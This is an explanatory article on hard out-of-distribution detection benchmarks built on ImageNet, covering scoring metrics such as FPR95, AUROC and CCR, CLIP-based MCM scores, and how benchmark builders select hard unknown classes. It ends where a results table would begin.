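# Hard out-of-distribution detection benchmarks on ImageNet, with closed and open vocabularies

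## What the detector has to do and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes that a classifier covers. An ordinary image classifier spreads probability over a fixed list of labels and returns the most probable one, whatever the picture shows. If it has labels only for animals, it will label a photograph of a car as an animal. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that deep networks often make such errors with very high confidence. An OOD detector lets the system refuse to label the image, which may mean handing it to a person or giving no answer.

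The task starts from a list of classes, called the in-distribution (ID) classes. An ID image shows an object from at least one of these classes, and an OOD image shows none. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply this strictly. If the list includes dogs, a picture with a dog in the background is ID, even if its main subject is something else.

For each image, the detector computes a single number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold λ. If the score is at least λ, the system accepts the image as ID and names its class; otherwise it rejects the image as OOD. From here on, a higher score always means "more likely ID". Some papers use the opposite sign, including *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a standard software package and collection of tests for the field. The sign doesn't affect a detector's performance, but anyone copying a formula needs to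 know which convention it follows.

The simplest common score is the maximum softmax probability. Softmax turns a classifier's raw outputs into positive shares that add up to one, and the score is the largest share. The threshold λ has no natural value. In one illustration by Bitterwolf and colleagues, two different classifiers both had a threshold of 38%, so an image passed even if its top label got a share of only 40%. Testers usually set λ so that 95% of the ID images pass.

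### ImageNet and WordNet

Large-scale tests mostly take their ID classes from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted by the object they show. Its categories come from WordNet, an English lexical database that groups synonyms into synsets, one for each concept. A word with two meanings therefore belongs to two synsets. For example, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that *crane* the bird and *crane* the machine are separate synsets, and both are ImageNet classes.

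WordNet also links each concept to broader and narrower ones, forming a tree. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) trace one branch from animal through vertebrate, bird and aquatic bird to swan.

The full collection, ImageNet-21K, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. Its labels overlap, since "chair" and "furniture" are both classes. Each image has one label, which can come from any level of the tree, so one photograph of a cow can be labeled "cow" and another "animal".

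ImageNet-1K is the 1,000-class subset of ImageNet used in the yearly ImageNet recognition challenge. The organisers chose the classes, called synsets, so that none is an ancestor of another, and they made part of the list very fine-grained by including 120 breeds of dog (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep hidden.

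OOD benchmarks therefore take their ID test images from the validation set, but some don't use all of it. Zhang and colleagues test on 45,000 images and keep 5,000 for tuning. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses 48,365, leaving out 655 that show no ImageNet-1K class and 980 that its annotators could not decide on.

No ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another, but a class from the rest of ImageNet-21K can be a parent or child of an ImageNet-1K class, as Bitterwolf and colleagues stress. A label from outside ImageNet-1K therefore does not prove that an image is OOD.

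### Which changes should count

Test images can differ from training images in two ways. In a semantic shift, different classes appear. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, for instance in style, source or quality. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. Its example of a semantic shift is a system encountering a bicycle when it has no class for bicycles, and its example of a covariate shift is the system operating at night, when familiar objects look different.

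OOD detection here concerns semantic shift. A blurred photograph of a dog is still an ID image if dogs are on the list, so rejecting it is a mistake. One test for this mistake is the full-spectrum setting, named by Zhang and colleagues, which adds corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles such as artwork, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the ID side, all of ImageNet-1K classes. The detector should accept all of these and still reject the OOD images.

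The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) groups OOD detection into a family of five related problems. In one of them, sensory anomaly detection, the goal is to detect covariate shift. A method that is good at detecting distribution shift in general may therefore be unsuitable for a semantic test, because it will also flag a blurred image of a known class, such as a dog.

In practice, the two shifts tend to occur together. If the ID images come from ImageNet and the OOD images from another collection, they may differ in camera, framing or resolution as well as in content, and a detector can score well by picking up the differences unrelated to content. Rozumnyi and colleagues raise this concern about OOD sets from outside the ImageNet-1K pipeline. Such differences also exist within the ID data. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, the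 validation images date from up to three years after the training images.

Open-set recognition, a related task, requires the system to reject OOD images and also assign the correct class to the images it accepts. If the system accepts a photograph of a beagle but labels it "basset", it has made an error in open-set recognition but not in OOD detection, because the image is ID and was accepted.

Rozumnyi and colleagues remark that authors often use the names "open-set recognition" and "OOD detection" interchangeably. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that the main difference was always in the test set-up, because open-set work divided the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. They add that this practice has since become part of hard OOD detection. The difference still matters when reading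 results, because the two standard measures of detection ignore whether accepted images got the right label. A careful paper therefore also reports ID classification accuracy.

### FPR95 and AUROC

FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. Suppose a test has 100 ID images and 40 OOD images, and the tester sets the threshold λ so that 95 of the ID images score at or above it. If 18 of the OOD images also score at or above λ, FPR95 is 18/40, or 45%.

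FPR95 does not depend on the ratio of OOD to ID images, so it is easy to compare across tests but also easy to misread as a forecast of what share of accepted images will be OOD. In the example, the system accepts 113 images, of which 18 (about 16%) are OOD. With 400 OOD images instead of 40, the same detector would accept 180 of them. FPR95 would still be 45%, but about 65% of the accepted images would be OOD.

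Zhang and colleagues define a formal objective, open space risk, that is close to this second kind of number. It is the share of OOD images accepted divided by the sum of the shares of OOD and ID images accepted. Here that is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.95), or about 0.32. A detector could score well on this measure alone by accepting only a handful of images that are very likely to be ID. FPR95 prevents this by fixing the share of ID images that the detector must accept.

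FPR95 can refer to two different quantities, depending on which class counts as positive. The definition above treats ID as positive. If OOD is positive instead, the threshold is set where the detector rejects 95% of the OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images it wrongly rejects. In the example, the detector would have to reject 38 of the 40 OOD images. If raising the threshold far enough to do that also rejects 30 of the 100 ID images, this second FPR95 is 30%, for the same detector and the same images.

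Published papers use both versions. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) lists papers on each side and some that do not say which they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. Papers can differ even when they use the same test images. Zhang and colleagues define OOD as the positive class, but *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses their ImageNet benchmark and computes FPR95 with ID as positive.

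*Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) misstates FPR95 as the false positive rate at a 95% true *negative* rate. That would always be 5%, since the two rates add up to one. The paper's results table shows that it actually uses a 95% true positive rate, with ID as the positive class. For a detector called MCM, explained below, the table gives an average of 42.74%, the same figure that *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports under that definition.

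AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting as half. For example, three ID images with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two OOD images with scores 0.6 and 0.3 form six pairs. The ID image scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score can change FPR95 but not AUROC.

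A drawback of AUROC is that it averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. It can therefore rank detectors differently from FPR95. In the ImageNet-1K comparison by Ming and colleagues, averaged over four OOD sets, a trained detector called MOS has a better FPR95 than MCM with the smaller of two image encoders (39.97% against 42.74%) but a worse AUROC (90.11% against 90.77%).

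### Comparing an image with class names

Many recent detectors are built on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model that can be used to measure how well an image fits a phrase. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both turn their input into vectors in the same space. Training uses large batches of pairs, and the objective raises the cosine similarity between the two vectors of each true pair and lowers it for all the mismatched combinations in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

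To classify an image with CLIP, one puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the resulting phrases through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because it takes no training images of the classes, and their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. Using the template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5.

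Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the method of Ming and colleagues, turns the same similarities into a detection score. Let s₁, …, s_K be the cosine similarities between an image x and the K class names on the ID list. Then

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply the softmax separates the similarities. The score is the largest softmax share among the ID names.

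Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22 with the three names on the list. At τ = 0.01 the exponents are 30, 24 and 22. Dividing each exponential by exp(30) leaves 1, 0.0025 and 0.0003, so the top share is 1/1.0028, or about 0.997. At τ = 1 the same similarities give a top share of only 0.349, barely more than the 0.333 of an even split.

Both temperatures are in use. Ming and colleagues take τ = 1 by default, and Rozumnyi and colleagues use 0.01, which is also the sharpest setting that CLIP's own training allowed, as its developers capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100. The choice affects more than the look of the numbers, because it can change the order of the images:

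| Similarities with the three names | MCM at τ = 0.01 | MCM at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.997 | 0.349 |
| 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.987 | 0.345 |
| 0.30, 0.29, 0.10 | 0.731 | 0.356 |

The image in the bottom row has the lowest score at temperature 0.01 and the highest at temperature 1. At a low temperature, the score depends mainly on the gap between the best-matching name and the runner-up, which is tiny for this image. At a high temperature, the score is close to 1/K plus a small term proportional to the gap between the best-matching name and the average of all names, which is large for this image. Reordering the images changes AUROC and can change FPR95, so an MCM result is incomplete without its temperature.

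Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the MCM score unchanged, so the score measures how far one name stands out from the others, not how well the image fits that name in absolute terms. When Ming and colleagues used the highest cosine similarity itself as the score, average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K was worse, at 69.08% against 42.74% for MCM with the same encoder. They attribute the gap to OOD images, which tend to have nearly equal similarities with all the names.

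They also prove that, where this near-equality holds, the softmax cannot do worse than the raw similarity if the temperature is above a certain bound. For one test with 100 ID classes, they estimate the bound at about 0.65. Their default temperature of 1 is above the bound but 0.01 is below it, so support for the lower setting has to come from experiments.

Scoring by name causes a problem when two classes share a name, which doesn't affect a classifier trained on numbered labels. If both ImageNet classes called "crane" are listed as "crane", their text vectors are identical, so any image is equally similar to both. Neither class can then receive more than half of the softmax total, and even a perfect photograph of a crane scores at most 0.5. Rewording one of the names fixes this.

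### What the class list decides

CLIP's training data very probably contains pictures of almost any class that an ImageNet benchmark could count as unknown. Radford and colleagues gathered the training pairs by searching for 500,000 terms, including every WordNet synset, and ImageNet's classes are all WordNet synsets. For CLIP, then, "OOD" can't simply mean "unlike the training data", although it can for a classifier trained from scratch on the ID classes.

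The definition of OOD must therefore depend on the list of class names. Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the task's ID classes, not the pretraining data, and Miyai and colleagues likewise call an image OOD when it belongs to none of the classes the user named. If the list consists of "dog" and "cat", a photograph of a wolf is OOD, however many wolves appeared in the 400 million pretraining pairs. Adding "wolf" to the list makes the same photograph ID, with no change to the model.

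Because words can be added to the list, what a detector is given before the test matters. The term "open vocabulary" can be misleading here because it has two meanings. *CHiLS* (2023), a paper on zero-shot classification, uses it for models such as CLIP that can classify with any list of descriptions instead of a fixed set. In OOD detection, it also describes a way of running a test, and the same CLIP model can be used in either of the following settings.

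In the closed-vocabulary setting, the full list of ID classes is fixed beforehand. A detector that needs training gets images of every class, while a zero-shot detector such as MCM gets only the class names.

In the open-vocabulary setting, a detector trains on images of some ID classes and must also accept images of other ID classes for which it is given only the names. Li and colleagues learn text inputs for CLIP from example images, training on the first 10% of the ID classes and supplying only names for the other 90%. At test time, the detector has to distinguish ID images from classes it wasn't trained on from OOD images.

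## Deciding what makes an unknown image hard

The class list determines which images are OOD, but some of them are much easier to reject than others. If the list names only breeds of dog, a wolf is harder to reject than a car. Researchers call the difficult images "hard" or "near" OOD. Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, describe them as having features similar to those of ID images, and note that MCM often accepts them. This description does not specify which kind of similarity matters. Benchmark builders have chosen images using WordNet distance, visual similarity, a model's confidence, the background and human labellers' mistakes, and these criteria often select different images.

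### Closeness in meaning and in looks

Distance in the WordNet tree can be used to choose hard unknown classes without a model. Ming and colleagues used it to build a small test. ImageNet-10 has ten ImageNet-1K classes, including Swiss mountain dog, bullfrog and container ship. For ImageNet-20, they picked twenty other classes near these in WordNet, such as timber wolf, spotted salamander and sailboat. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, MCM has an FPR95 of 5.00%, against an average of 0.33% on four far OOD sets. With ImageNet-20 as ID, its FPR95 is 12.91% on ImageNet-10 and 2.60% on the far sets. Closeness in meaning makes the task harder here, although MCM still does well. The pairing is loose, since ImageNet-20 includes starfish, which has no obvious partner in ImageNet-10. SSB-hard applies the same idea on a larger scale, using unknown classes from outside ImageNet-1K.

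Related classes often look alike, but a benchmark builder who cares about visual similarity has to judge it separately from relatedness. An extreme case is the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class. An expert tells the two apart by a black line across the viceroy's hindwing. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet-1K classifiers in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, and every one labeled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. Another of their examples is a cue ball and a ping-pong ball, which differ mainly in what people use them for.

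Whether a test should include pairs of lookalike animals depends on the application. A butterfly survey needs to separate viceroys from monarchs, while a photo album may not need to. Galil and colleagues keep the lookalikes by default, but their software lets users remove them.

### Letting one classifier choose

Judging millions of candidate images by eye is slow, so some benchmark builders let a model make the first selection. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They removed the images of all ImageNet-1K classes from the full ImageNet collection and ran the rest through a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They kept the images that the network assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence, measured by the maximum softmax probability. From these, they selected 2,000 visually clear images by hand. The ID images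 in their test come from 200 ImageNet-1K classes that cover most of the broad categories.

Earlier tests used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs as unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues drew the unknowns in ImageNet-O from the same collection as the ID classes to reduce differences unrelated to content, and the confidence filter removes images that a simple cue would identify as unknown. The filter also keeps images that a search for related classes could miss, such as those of verdigris, the green coating on old copper, and the photosphere, the visible surface of a star.

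Selecting images with a ResNet-50 largely determines that model's own test result. If the filter's cutoff is at or above λ, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector accepts every selected image as ID. FPR95 is then 100%, however good the model is on other unknown images. It matters more whether the images are also hard for models that weren't used to select them.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that different models share weaknesses in detecting OOD images. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD as the positive class. Unlike AUROC, AUPR has a chance level that depends on the mix of images. With 2,000 OOD images and 10,000 ID images (50 for each of the 200 classes), chance is 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. ResNet-50 reached 16.2%, the deeper ResNet-152 18.0%, and DeiT-base, a transformer with a quite different architecture, 24.8%.

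Wider comparisons show how far the selection favors every model except the one that made it. Among the 525 classifiers of Galil and colleagues, ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O, and many of the others did well. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of eight classifiers and reported the best result for every test set. Three of the classifiers are enough to show the pattern:

| Best FPR95 (%) | ImageNet-O | SSB-hard | Textures |
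|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 33.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6 | 51.4 | 22.4 |
| EVA02-L | 18.0 | 33.1 | 21.2 |

All three sets are easier for the newer models, but ImageNet-O changes most. Among the fourteen other sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared with their own, it drops from second hardest for ResNet-50 to eighth hardest for EVA02-L. For EVA02-L, Textures is harder than ImageNet-O, even though Textures is a collection of surface patterns that nobody selected for difficulty.

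Some of this drop comes instead from EVA02-L's training on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-O's images. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such training makes their test trivial. DINOv3-7B was pretrained without labels, and Rozumnyi and colleagues then added a linear classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, so it did not use the ImageNet-21K labels. Its 30.6% suggests that exposure to those labels is not the whole explanation, although its pretraining may have included some of the images.

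### A separate ranking for each model

Galil and colleagues respond to this bias by building a new test for every model. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a classifier and a detection score. The default score is the maximum softmax probability.
2. Take the classes of ImageNet-21K and remove the ID classes, their ancestors and descendants in WordNet, duplicates, and classes that tend to appear in the same picture as an ID class, such as "pool table" with "pool ball". Drop classes with fewer than 200 images. For each remaining class, set aside 150 images for ranking and 50 for testing.
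3. Average the detection score over the 150 ranking images. This average is the class's severity score. A high value means that the classifier tends to mistake the class for an ID class.
4. Sort the classes by severity score and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list.
5. Take eleven windows at evenly spaced positions, from the start of the list (level 0) to the end (level 10), and test the detector on the 50 held-out images of each class in the window.

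If 11,000 classes remained after step 2, level 0 would hold the 1,000 easiest, level 5 would hold classes 5,001 to 6,000, and level 10 would hold the 1,000 hardest. Using separate images for ranking and testing prevents a class from landing in level 10 just because a few of its test images happened to score high.

AUROC fell for every model as severity rose and was near chance at level 10. Galil and colleagues infer that hardness is "usually subjective" because most classes appeared at every level for at least one model. But a few classes, including the viceroy, reached level 10 for most or all models.

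CLIP's advantage depended on the severity level. Averaged over all levels, the best CLIP model had a higher AUROC than 96% of the other models, but its lead shrank as severity rose, and at level 10 it was below the median. A similar shift occurred among three ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. The one trained as part of CLIP was ahead up to level 6 and behind after that.

Galil and colleagues suspect that the class names cause this. "Monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word, so CLIP's text vector for "monarch butterfly" may also match pictures of butterflies that look different from a monarch. A classifier trained on numbered labels does not have this problem. They did not test this explanation separately. They used the highest cosine similarity as CLIP's score, so the result may differ for MCM.

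Galil and colleagues' results show that models rank similarly at neighboring levels but less so at the extremes. The rank correlation is 0.993 between levels 5 and 6, 0.576 between levels 5 and 10, and 0.376 between levels 0 and 10. They conclude that testing at a few levels is usually enough because rankings are similar across levels, but the lower correlations make a test on easy unknowns a poor guide to which model will do best on the hardest ones.

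Tailored tests make models harder to compare, because each model is tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that scores at level 10 can still be compared. Suppose Z is the hardest group for model A, K is the hardest group for model B, and A's AUROC on Z is higher than B's on K. A should do at least as well on K as on Z, since Z is A's hardest group, so A beats B on K, where both are tested on the same images.

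The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average scores also have the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. Suppose all ID images score between 0.6 and 0.8. If every image of one OOD class scores 0.59, the class average is 0.59 and AUROC is 100%. If half the images of another class score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the average is only 0.5, but AUROC is 50%. The procedure would wrongly rank the first class as harder. Even where the assumption holds, the argument covers only K, the group hardest for B, and B could still do better than A on Z.

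### Agreement between models, and human mistakes

A compromise is to keep images that are hard for several models. Everyone can then use the same test set, and it depends less on any single model. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for vision-language models. It classes a case as hard if all the selecting models flag it and as simple if only some do, and people then check the selection. Only the selection rule applies here, because *OODBench* defines OOD differently. Its definition covers familiar objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form, most of which would count as ID here.

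Requiring more models to fail on an image before counting it as hard can also raise the share of mislabeled images, as Guo (2026) found for ordinary classification in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. A classifier can fail because the image is difficult or because its label is wrong, and a filter that keeps failures doesn't separate the two. In the ImageNet validation set, which Guo used, a later relabeling by people shows that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the study got wrong, 61% were mislabeled.

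Guo's formula for the share of wrong labels among the images that the filter keeps is θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all images that it keeps. With θ = 61%, π = 11.1% and f = 3.8%, c is about 21%. The same calculation gives less than 2% for correctly labeled images, so a wrongly labeled image was more than ten times as likely to be kept.

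A confidence filter should have a similar effect on OOD sets, though Guo did not study them. If a supposedly unknown image contains an overlooked ID object, a good classifier will rightly be confident about it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate images contain such an object, and the filter keeps 60% of these but only 6% of the true OOD images. That leaves 30 contaminated images and 57 true OOD images, which raises contamination from 5% to about 34%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ID object in about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they inspected.

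Careful selection by hand can limit the number of wrong labels. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult ID images from the same paper as ImageNet-O, also combines a ResNet-50 filter with manual selection. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet.

An image can also count as hard because people mislabeled it. Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from validation images that have an ImageNet-1K label but show something outside the ImageNet-1K classes. For example, an image of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, is labeled "electric ray". They judged 358 of the 655 images to show a close sibling of the labeled class, such as another breed or a related species. The other 297 show something less closely related, so people's mistakes do not depend only on how close two classes are in WordNet.

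This kind of difficulty carries over well between models. Fi-ImageNet-1k was the hardest set for all eight classifiers. Their best FPR95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2% on it, compared with 18.0% to 69.2% on ImageNet-O. Fi-ImageNet-1k is small, which adds some uncertainty, but Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that the 95% margin of error on FPR95 is below 3.9 percentage points.

### A shared background

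An unknown image can also resemble ID images in everything except the object. The usual test for this uses Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The two classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and the dataset's builder controls how often each appears on its typical background. If 90% of waterbirds are on water and 90% of landbirds are on land, a classifier can get most answers right using only the background. The OOD images show similar land and water scenes without a bird.

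Ming, Yin and Li introduced this test in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021). When 70% of the training birds were on their typical background, average FPR95 was 74.22% for OOD images with the shared backgrounds and 37.35% for other OOD images. For images with the shared backgrounds, average FPR95 rose from 59.89% when the training backgrounds carried no information about the class to 74.39% when 90% of the training birds were on their typical background. The classifier often classified pictures of water as waterbirds and pictures of land as landbirds, which confirms that it relied on the background.

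Ming and colleagues repeated the test with three scores based on CLIP. One is MCM. Another is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a CLIP model fine-tuned on the ID images. The last is the Mahalanobis score, which uses no text. It measures how close an image's feature vector is to the average vector of the nearest ID class, with an adjustment for how much the features normally vary. The table sets the results beside those for the WordNet-based test:

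| FPR95 (%) | Waterbirds as ID, shared backgrounds as OOD | ImageNet-10 as ID, ImageNet-20 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, fine-tuned | 39.57 | 9.38 |
| MCM | 5.87 | 5.00 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.21 | 78.32 |

Ming and colleagues attribute fine-tuned MSP's poor result on Waterbirds to its training, which exposed the model to the link between bird and background. MCM had no such training. The Mahalanobis score is the best of the three on one test and by far the worst on the other, so neither test can replace the other as a general measure of hardness.

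The Waterbirds result also calls for some caution, because the ID images are composites and the OOD images are ordinary scenes. A detector that works on visual features might therefore benefit from traces of the editing. An empty lake is also very different in meaning from a bird, so the test shows whether a detector relies on the background, but not whether it can tell one kind of bird from another.

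### The number of known classes

All the criteria so far concern the unknown images, but the same images can be easy or hard depending on the length of the ID list. Ming and colleagues ran MCM with the same CLIP-B/16 model and the same four far OOD sets (plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures) against ID lists of different lengths.

| FPR95 (%) | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
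|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet-20 | 1.02 | 2.55 | 4.40 | 2.43 | 2.60 |
| ImageNet-100 | 18.13 | 36.45 | 34.52 | 41.22 | 32.58 |
| ImageNet-1K | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 |

One reason for the increase is that each added name gives an unknown image another chance to match. Suppose an OOD image has a 0.1% chance of closely matching any one name, independently of the others. The chance that it matches at least one of K names is then 1 − 0.999^K, which is about 1% for 10 names, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Matches to real names are not independent, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

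At the temperature of 1 used here, MCM depends mainly on the gap between an image's similarity to its best-matching name and its average similarity to all names. An ID image usually matches its own class name best, so adding names does little to widen the gap. An OOD image may match any new name better than all the earlier ones, which widens its gap and moves its score closer to those of the ID images.

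However, the class lists in the table differ in content as well as length. Ming and colleagues chose ImageNet-10 to imitate the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and ImageNet-20 because it is close to ImageNet-10. ImageNet-100 is a random sample of ImageNet-1K classes. ImageNet-10 contains only vehicles and animals, which are easy to tell from plants, scenes and textures. The full ImageNet-1K list includes classes such as "valley" and "honeycomb", which are much closer to such images. A longer list also makes it more likely that a supposedly unknown picture contains an ID object.

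Other results from the same paper show that the length of the class list alone does not make a test hard. MCM's average FPR95 on the four sets is 7.09% with CUB-200, a list of 200 bird species, and 1.86% with Food-101, a list of 101 dishes. Both lists are longer than ImageNet-100 but cover a much narrower range of subjects, so a landscape or a fabric matches most of their names about equally well. To measure the effect of length alone, a tester could draw many random lists of each size from ImageNet-1K and average the results, using only OOD images that contain no object from the full ImageNet-1K list.

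## Dividing ImageNet-1K into known and unknown classes

One way to build a hard test is to split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K into ID and OOD classes. All the images then come from one collection of web photographs with one labeling process, so they differ little in source, style and quality, and most of the remaining shift is semantic. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...*, recommend this approach for hard tests, citing earlier work in which detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

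Even when the known and unknown classes come from one dataset, visual cues unrelated to the object, such as the background, can reveal its class. For example, pet dogs often appear indoors and wolves outdoors. An image with an OOD label can also contain an ID object. But no ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another, so an OOD label can't be a broader or narrower name for an ID class.

The main drawback of dividing ImageNet-1K is that testers have to train a new classifier on the ID classes alone. They can't use the many published ImageNet-1K classifiers, because those were trained on all 1,000 classes and have already learned the OOD classes from labeled images. CLIP needs no retraining, because it learned from image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet labels.

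### Three protocols with negative classes

Some earlier tests divided ImageNet at random, which gives no control over how similar the known and unknown classes are. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) instead used WordNet to build three splits, P1, P2 and P3. Each split has known classes, which are ID, and unknown classes, which are OOD and appear only in the test. Each also has negative classes, which are outside the ID list too, but which a detector may train on to learn what to reject.

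| Protocol | Known (ID) | Negative | Unknown (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

Palechor and colleagues picked negative classes that are close in meaning to the known classes, or that at least fall between the known and unknown ones. They cite earlier evidence that training on very distant negatives does not help. They split the ImageNet training images of the known and negative classes into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and test on the 50 official validation images of each class. P1 has 5,800 ID and 8,300 OOD test images, P2 has 1,500 and 2,750, and P3 has 7,550 and 8,200.

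The protocols differ in how hard they are for closed-set classification, where every image is ID and the classifier only has to name its class, and for open-set classification, where it must also reject OOD images. Palechor and colleagues describe P1 as hard for closed-set classification, because the classifier has to tell 116 kinds of dog apart, but easy for open-set classification, because the unknowns are things like bagels, ambulances and accordions. They suggest using P1 to test ordinary OOD detectors.

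They describe P3, by contrast, as easier in the closed set and harder in the open set. Its known and unknown classes come from the same broad groups, and they thought it "very unlikely" that OOD detectors could separate them. P2 is in between, because its unknown animals are fairly distant from hunting dogs in meaning but share features such as fur. P2 is also small enough to use for tuning a method's settings before running the method on P1 and P3.

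These short descriptions only approximate the published class lists. P1's "all dog classes" omit the whippet and the Italian greyhound, which are both in ImageNet-1K. P2's "other four-legged animals" include eight toy dog breeds, including the Chihuahua and the papillon. These breeds account for 400 of the 2,750 OOD images, so a detector that accepted every toy dog and rejected every other unknown animal would have an FPR95 of 14.5%.

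P3 is less uniformly hard than its description suggests. It divides 13 groups, such as dogs, birds, furniture and boats, among known, negative and unknown classes, but only 48 of the 164 unknown classes belong to these groups. The other 116, which account for about 71% of the OOD images, are 48 kinds of clothing, 36 reptiles, 17 hoofed animals, 12 vegetables and three aircraft. P3 has no known classes in any of these categories.

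At the other extreme, some of P3's unknown classes are almost impossible to separate from known ones. "Laptop" is known, but "notebook", meaning the computer, is unknown. "Mushroom" is unknown because WordNet files it under vegetables, while "bolete", a type of mushroom, is a known class under fungi. When a detector accepts an image from one of these unknown classes, the error may be due to the class list.

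### Scoring detection and classification together

Because AUROC and FPR95 ignore classification errors, Palechor and colleagues use the correct classification rate (CCR), which counts an ID image only if the system both accepts it and names its class correctly. Let p(x) be the highest probability that the classifier gives to any known class for image x, and let θ be the threshold. Then

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\#\{\text{ID images with the correct top class and } p(x) > \theta\}}{\#\{\text{ID images}\}}$$

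$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\#\{\text{OOD images with } p(x) > \theta\}}{\#\{\text{OOD images}\}}$$

If a system at some threshold accepts 80 of 100 ID images, labels 72 of those 80 correctly, and accepts 5 of 50 OOD images, its CCR is 72% at a false positive rate of 10%. Unlike with FPR95, the tester fixes the share of OOD images accepted and reports the share of ID images that are both accepted and correctly labeled. At a false positive rate of 100%, the system accepts every image, so CCR equals closed-set accuracy.

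Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 120 epochs, or passes through the training data, with each of three losses:

- The softmax loss uses images of the known classes only.
- The background loss adds one extra class for all the negative images. Class weights stop this large class from dominating the training.
- The entropic open-set loss has no extra class. For a negative image, the target is an equal probability for every known class, which is 1/116 each in P1.

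The table gives the CCR on the test set after the last epoch:

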